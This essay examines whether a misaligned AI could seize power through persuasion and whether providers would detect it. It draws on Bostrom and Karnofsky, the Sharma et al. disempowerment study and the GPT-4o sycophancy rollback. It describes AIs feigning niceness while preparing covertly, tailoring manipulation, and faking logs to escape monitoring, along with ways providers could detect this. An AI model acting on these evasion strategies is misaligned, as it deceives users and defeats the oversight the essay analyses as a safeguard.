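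The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, win support and steer what people do.

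In Bostrom's scenario, the AI first becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It then prepares covertly, making a long-term plan while pretending to be nice, and only later acts openly. Much of the manipulation would presumably happen during the covert stage, when exposure would set the AI back most.

Later writers argue that an AI could be dangerous with much less ability. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) warns about a fairly "dumb" general AI that has one crucial capability, such as social manipulation. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes AIs no more capable than people. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could recruit human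 allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and pressure political leaders and company heads.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay from the time of GPT-3, doubts that short conversations can change people much, because evolution should have made humans hard for strangers to manipulate. It expects long relationships to have more influence. Human persuaders have little time for each person, but an AI companion could talk to someone for months and might influence them as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner. The effect could be temporary, as long as the person came back before it wore off.

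Some critics doubt that an AI could gain so much power this way. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, questions whether a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer and humans to a human and a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* argues that leaders such as Napoleon won followers through personal presence and accomplishments, which an AI limited to text or video would lack. A human front man could supply the presence, but the AI would then depend on that person.

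Experiments have weakened this objection with respect to persuasion by argument. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, notes that human experts matched AI persuaders only when the researchers artificially constrained the AI. But the participants were reconsidering policy issues or charitable donations. The experiments didn't test the much harder task of getting someone to take serious risks for an AI.

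### The objection that people would notice

Even a very persuasive AI might fail if people noticed what it was doing. Three writers who take the threat seriously raise this objection in order to answer it.

*Slightly super persuasion will do* also responds to the view that society adapts and pushes back. It argues that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and that an AI could wait for one too.

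*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a lie may persist even if its victims or other AIs try to expose it, because people often keep false beliefs despite efforts to correct them, as tobacco executives did about smoking. An AI that selects and summarizes what a politician reads could also leave corrections out or present them uncharitably.

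Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover but doubts they would be enough. He points out that people in civil wars and revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

These replies are mainly about what people would do with a warning, but the objection is stronger when it is about how many people could give one. A model's lie to 100 million users would go unchallenged only if all of them, and the model's provider, missed it or failed to act on it. How likely that is depends on what evidence the model leaves.

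### Which clues disappear and which appear

Most of the clues that exposed human operators would be missing. A chatbot doesn't open batches of accounts, pay for advertisements or collect money through a stranger's bank account, and it has no supervisor who expects a status report. Users have no false identity to uncover, and two users who receive the same advice from the same chatbot wouldn't find that odd.

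When a model manipulates people through its own provider's service, the provider at least has all of the conversations. It can search them for signs that the model is pushing people in a common direction, with the methods it already uses to group conversations in its logs.

It can also rerun the model. Nobody can send a human con man back to the start of a conversation to see what he would have written to a different person, but a provider can do this with a model thousands of times. The basic test has three steps:

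1. The provider collects prompts on one subject and removes the original replies.
2. It has the current model and an earlier version answer every prompt several times. It can also change one detail, such as the user's age or political party, to see whether the advice changes with it.
3. People or a separate model grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

Both versions answer the same prompts, so a difference between them can't come from an election or a holiday changing what users ask. This removes the drifting baseline that made it hard to detect a campaign by counting flags.

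Suppose a provider wants to know whether a new model favors one side of a policy question. If a share p of the old model's replies favor that side, the number of independent replies it needs from each version to detect a change of size d is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If p is 50%, detecting a shift of three percentage points takes about 4,400 replies from each version. Detecting a shift of one point takes nine times as many. A company that serves millions of conversations a day can easily collect either sample.

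A provider needs more replies if it doesn't already suspect a particular subject. If it tested 10,000 subjects this way, it would get about 500 false alarms even from a harmless model. To cut the false-alarm risk to one in a million for each subject, it would need about 18,000 replies per version, or some 365 million altogether.

Reruns show what the model would write next, but not where months of conversation would have led a real person, because different replies would have changed the person's later messages. A comparison between two versions also misses any bias they share. A model that could tell a test from a live conversation might behave well only in the test.

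When anyone can download a model, no provider has logs of its private use, but any researcher can rerun it.

### What 1.5 million conversations revealed

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the largest published study of this kind in early 2026. It examined ordinary use of a chatbot, with no suspected plot, for what it calls "disempowerment". A conversation disempowers someone, whether or not the AI wants anything, if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values.

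The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model removed those irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which users showed malicious intent. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers used Clio to group and summarize the results.

A transcript rarely shows what a person really values or does afterward. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, and counted it as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The last column below applies their rates to a service with 100 million conversations a day.

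| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Conversations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 1 in 300 | About 300,000 |

The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

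Claude distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing too readily and seldom by inventing facts. In some conversations it confirmed users' beliefs in elaborate plots against them, and the users then described larger ones. Other users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. Most users who acted on a false belief kept believing it, so they would have had no reason to complain.

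#### What the study could not see

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person over several weeks or learn about regrets the user never mentioned to Claude. They therefore consider their rates of actual harm a likely lower bound. Their first filter also missed about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The main classifier came within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a moderate case rated mild still counts as within one level.

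A model with a hidden aim could score well on these measures. If it gave a million undecided voters accurate facts that all happened to favor one candidate, each conversation might look helpful. The bias would be visible only when conversations were compared, and the study did not test whether they leaned the same way.

The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the increase was gradual, and the people giving feedback may have changed or become more willing to discuss their troubles. Giving old and new models the same prompts would help separate a change in Claude from a change in its users.

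They did use repeated sampling for a different question, whether training discourages disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts chosen to invite such replies. A preference model, which scores replies during training as a stand-in for human judgment, then picked the ones it rated highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. This preference model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, so a provider can't assume that ordinary training will remove the problem.

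### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally ran something close to a natural experiment when it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

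The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Risks from AI persuasion* had warned years earlier that training on simple customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

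#### What the tests missed

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations required for a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. A few expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favorable results and released the update.

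The A/B test gave a misleading result despite having a proper comparison group, because it measured what users liked. Sharma and colleagues found the same tendency in Claude's feedback data. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to conversations with signs that they had adopted a false belief. They gave lower ratings to conversations in which they had acted against their own values, presumably because many already regretted what they had done.

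#### What users noticed

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It spent the weekend watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, and it finished about 24 hours later, roughly five days after the release began.

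VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions. Someone whose business plan gets lavish praise may simply believe it. Comparing notes with people whose terrible plans got the same praise gives them a reason to discount it.

Users could also test the model on purpose. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg report about someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. One of the romance-site customers ran a similar test by creating a second dating profile, but a chatbot user can repeat the test in a minute, and other people can try the same prompt.

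#### Why subtle persuasion would be harder to catch

This was about the easiest case for users to detect. The flattery was overt, appeared in reply to almost any idea, and pushed everyone in a similar direction. Users also still remembered how ChatGPT had written the week before.

A model that tailored its persuasion could flatter one person, frighten another and give a third selected true facts. Users who compared those replies would find differences, but they expect a chatbot to answer different people differently. If the manipulation increased gradually over several versions, they would see no sudden change. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* says that an AI could often mislead people without lying, by emphasizing some evidence and leaving out the rest. Fact-checking individual replies would then find few errors.

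Even ordinary sycophancy can continue without causing an outcry. Eight months after the GPT-4o episode, excessive agreement was still the main way Claude distorted beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' sample. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, so most users would never have seen one.

### A few important people instead of millions

The detectability objection is much weaker if a model can get what it wants from a few people. *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that an AI could start with the head of an AI company, whose models write code for much of the world and talk to almost a billion people.

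Sampling works poorly against such a narrow effort. Suppose a provider examines 1.5 million conversations out of 100 million. If the model manipulates users in a million of them, the sample will contain about 15,000 examples. If it does so in only 20, the sample has a 26% chance of containing at least one, and the classifier must still recognize any example it contains.

Providers could watch conversations with powerful people more closely, but those customers have the strongest reasons to demand confidentiality. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that leading AI models would soon be on every classified and unclassified network in the department, according to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. A provider might have no access to conversations on a classified network.

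But powerful people have other advisers. A commenter on the same essay compares AIs to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the importance of their own field or have political biases, and who influence decisions but haven't been fatal to democracies. The essay's writer replies that a biased human adviser can't easily influence all the other decision-makers too, while an AI might advise the politician, the staff and the voters, and summarize the documents that pass between them.

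That reply partly revives the objection. An AI that has to shape everything around a politician needs many more conversations, memos and summaries, and each one leaves a record that someone could compare with the others. The model can't fully surround its target with supporting evidence while also limiting its exposure by talking to few people.

#### Noticing suspicion

People who suspect a chatbot of manipulating them might ask the chatbot itself, so it could learn of their suspicion sooner than most con men would. In the essay's hypothetical case, the politician asks for the evidence against the AI's claim about a loyal aide, and the AI gives only the weakest counterarguments. The AI could also drop the subject and wait. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to wait in this way, behaving well most of the time while people give them more work and access.

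A second AI from another company could check the first one's advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* recommends such checks, along with outside tests of truthfulness and limits on the memory that copies of a model share across a government. It says the checks probably wouldn't be enough. The second AI would have to be willing and able to expose the first, and people might dismiss a disagreement between the two as an ordinary mistake.

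Waiting is also risky for the model, because the provider might retrain or replace it while it is behaving well. If it never acts on its aims, they do no harm.

#### Acting before anyone responds

As with a human operator's campaign, detection helps only if somebody can still intervene. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because it controlled the service and had an earlier version ready, but it couldn't undo the effects of advice people had already followed. A model that needed only one signature, one money transfer or one copy of itself on another server might get it before anyone complained.

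Five days is a quick response to persuasion aimed at changing a whole society's opinions. *Risks from AI persuasion* predicts that AI companions and assistants will take years to spread and have their effect. A provider that checked regularly would therefore have many chances to catch a slow campaign, unless the campaign was mainly meant to prepare for one fast step.

### Whether the provider would look and tell

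A provider can hold all the evidence and still not search it, because searching costs money, intrudes on users' privacy and may reveal a fault that customers enjoy. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance and models' tendency to mirror users, but the company had not made that work part of its pre-release checks. It has since promised to treat behavioral faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

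Both companies deserve some credit for disclosure. OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake a week after the update, though only after the public had complained. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes left out important information. People who don't know a model has changed have less reason to compare its replies. Anthropic's researchers published unflattering findings about Claude without a comparable scandal, and released their prompts and rating scales so that other providers could repeat the work.

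However, no outsider can repeat the study on the original conversations. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use rated ones to study changes over a year.

The records also have to be trustworthy. Karnofsky imagines AIs exploiting security holes in a company's servers to create "fakery", so they appear to be working normally while they pursue something else. A provider would need to store its logs where the model couldn't change them and let someone else check them.

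Even trustworthy logs could be misread by the model analyzing them. In Sharma and colleagues' study, Claude models filtered, rated and summarized the conversations, most of which involved other Claude models. This seems reasonable for measuring sycophancy, and the researchers checked the ratings against human ones. But a Claude model grading whether Claude was manipulating people on purpose might share the same aim or blind spot. People or an unrelated model would have to read at least a random sample of the raw conversations, which would sacrifice some of the privacy that Clio was built to protect.

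*Slightly super persuasion will do* predicts that a manipulative AI would first approach the same people who would order a search of the logs. A company head who had come to trust the model completely might see no need for a search. An outside auditor with a legal right to the logs could search them without that person's permission.
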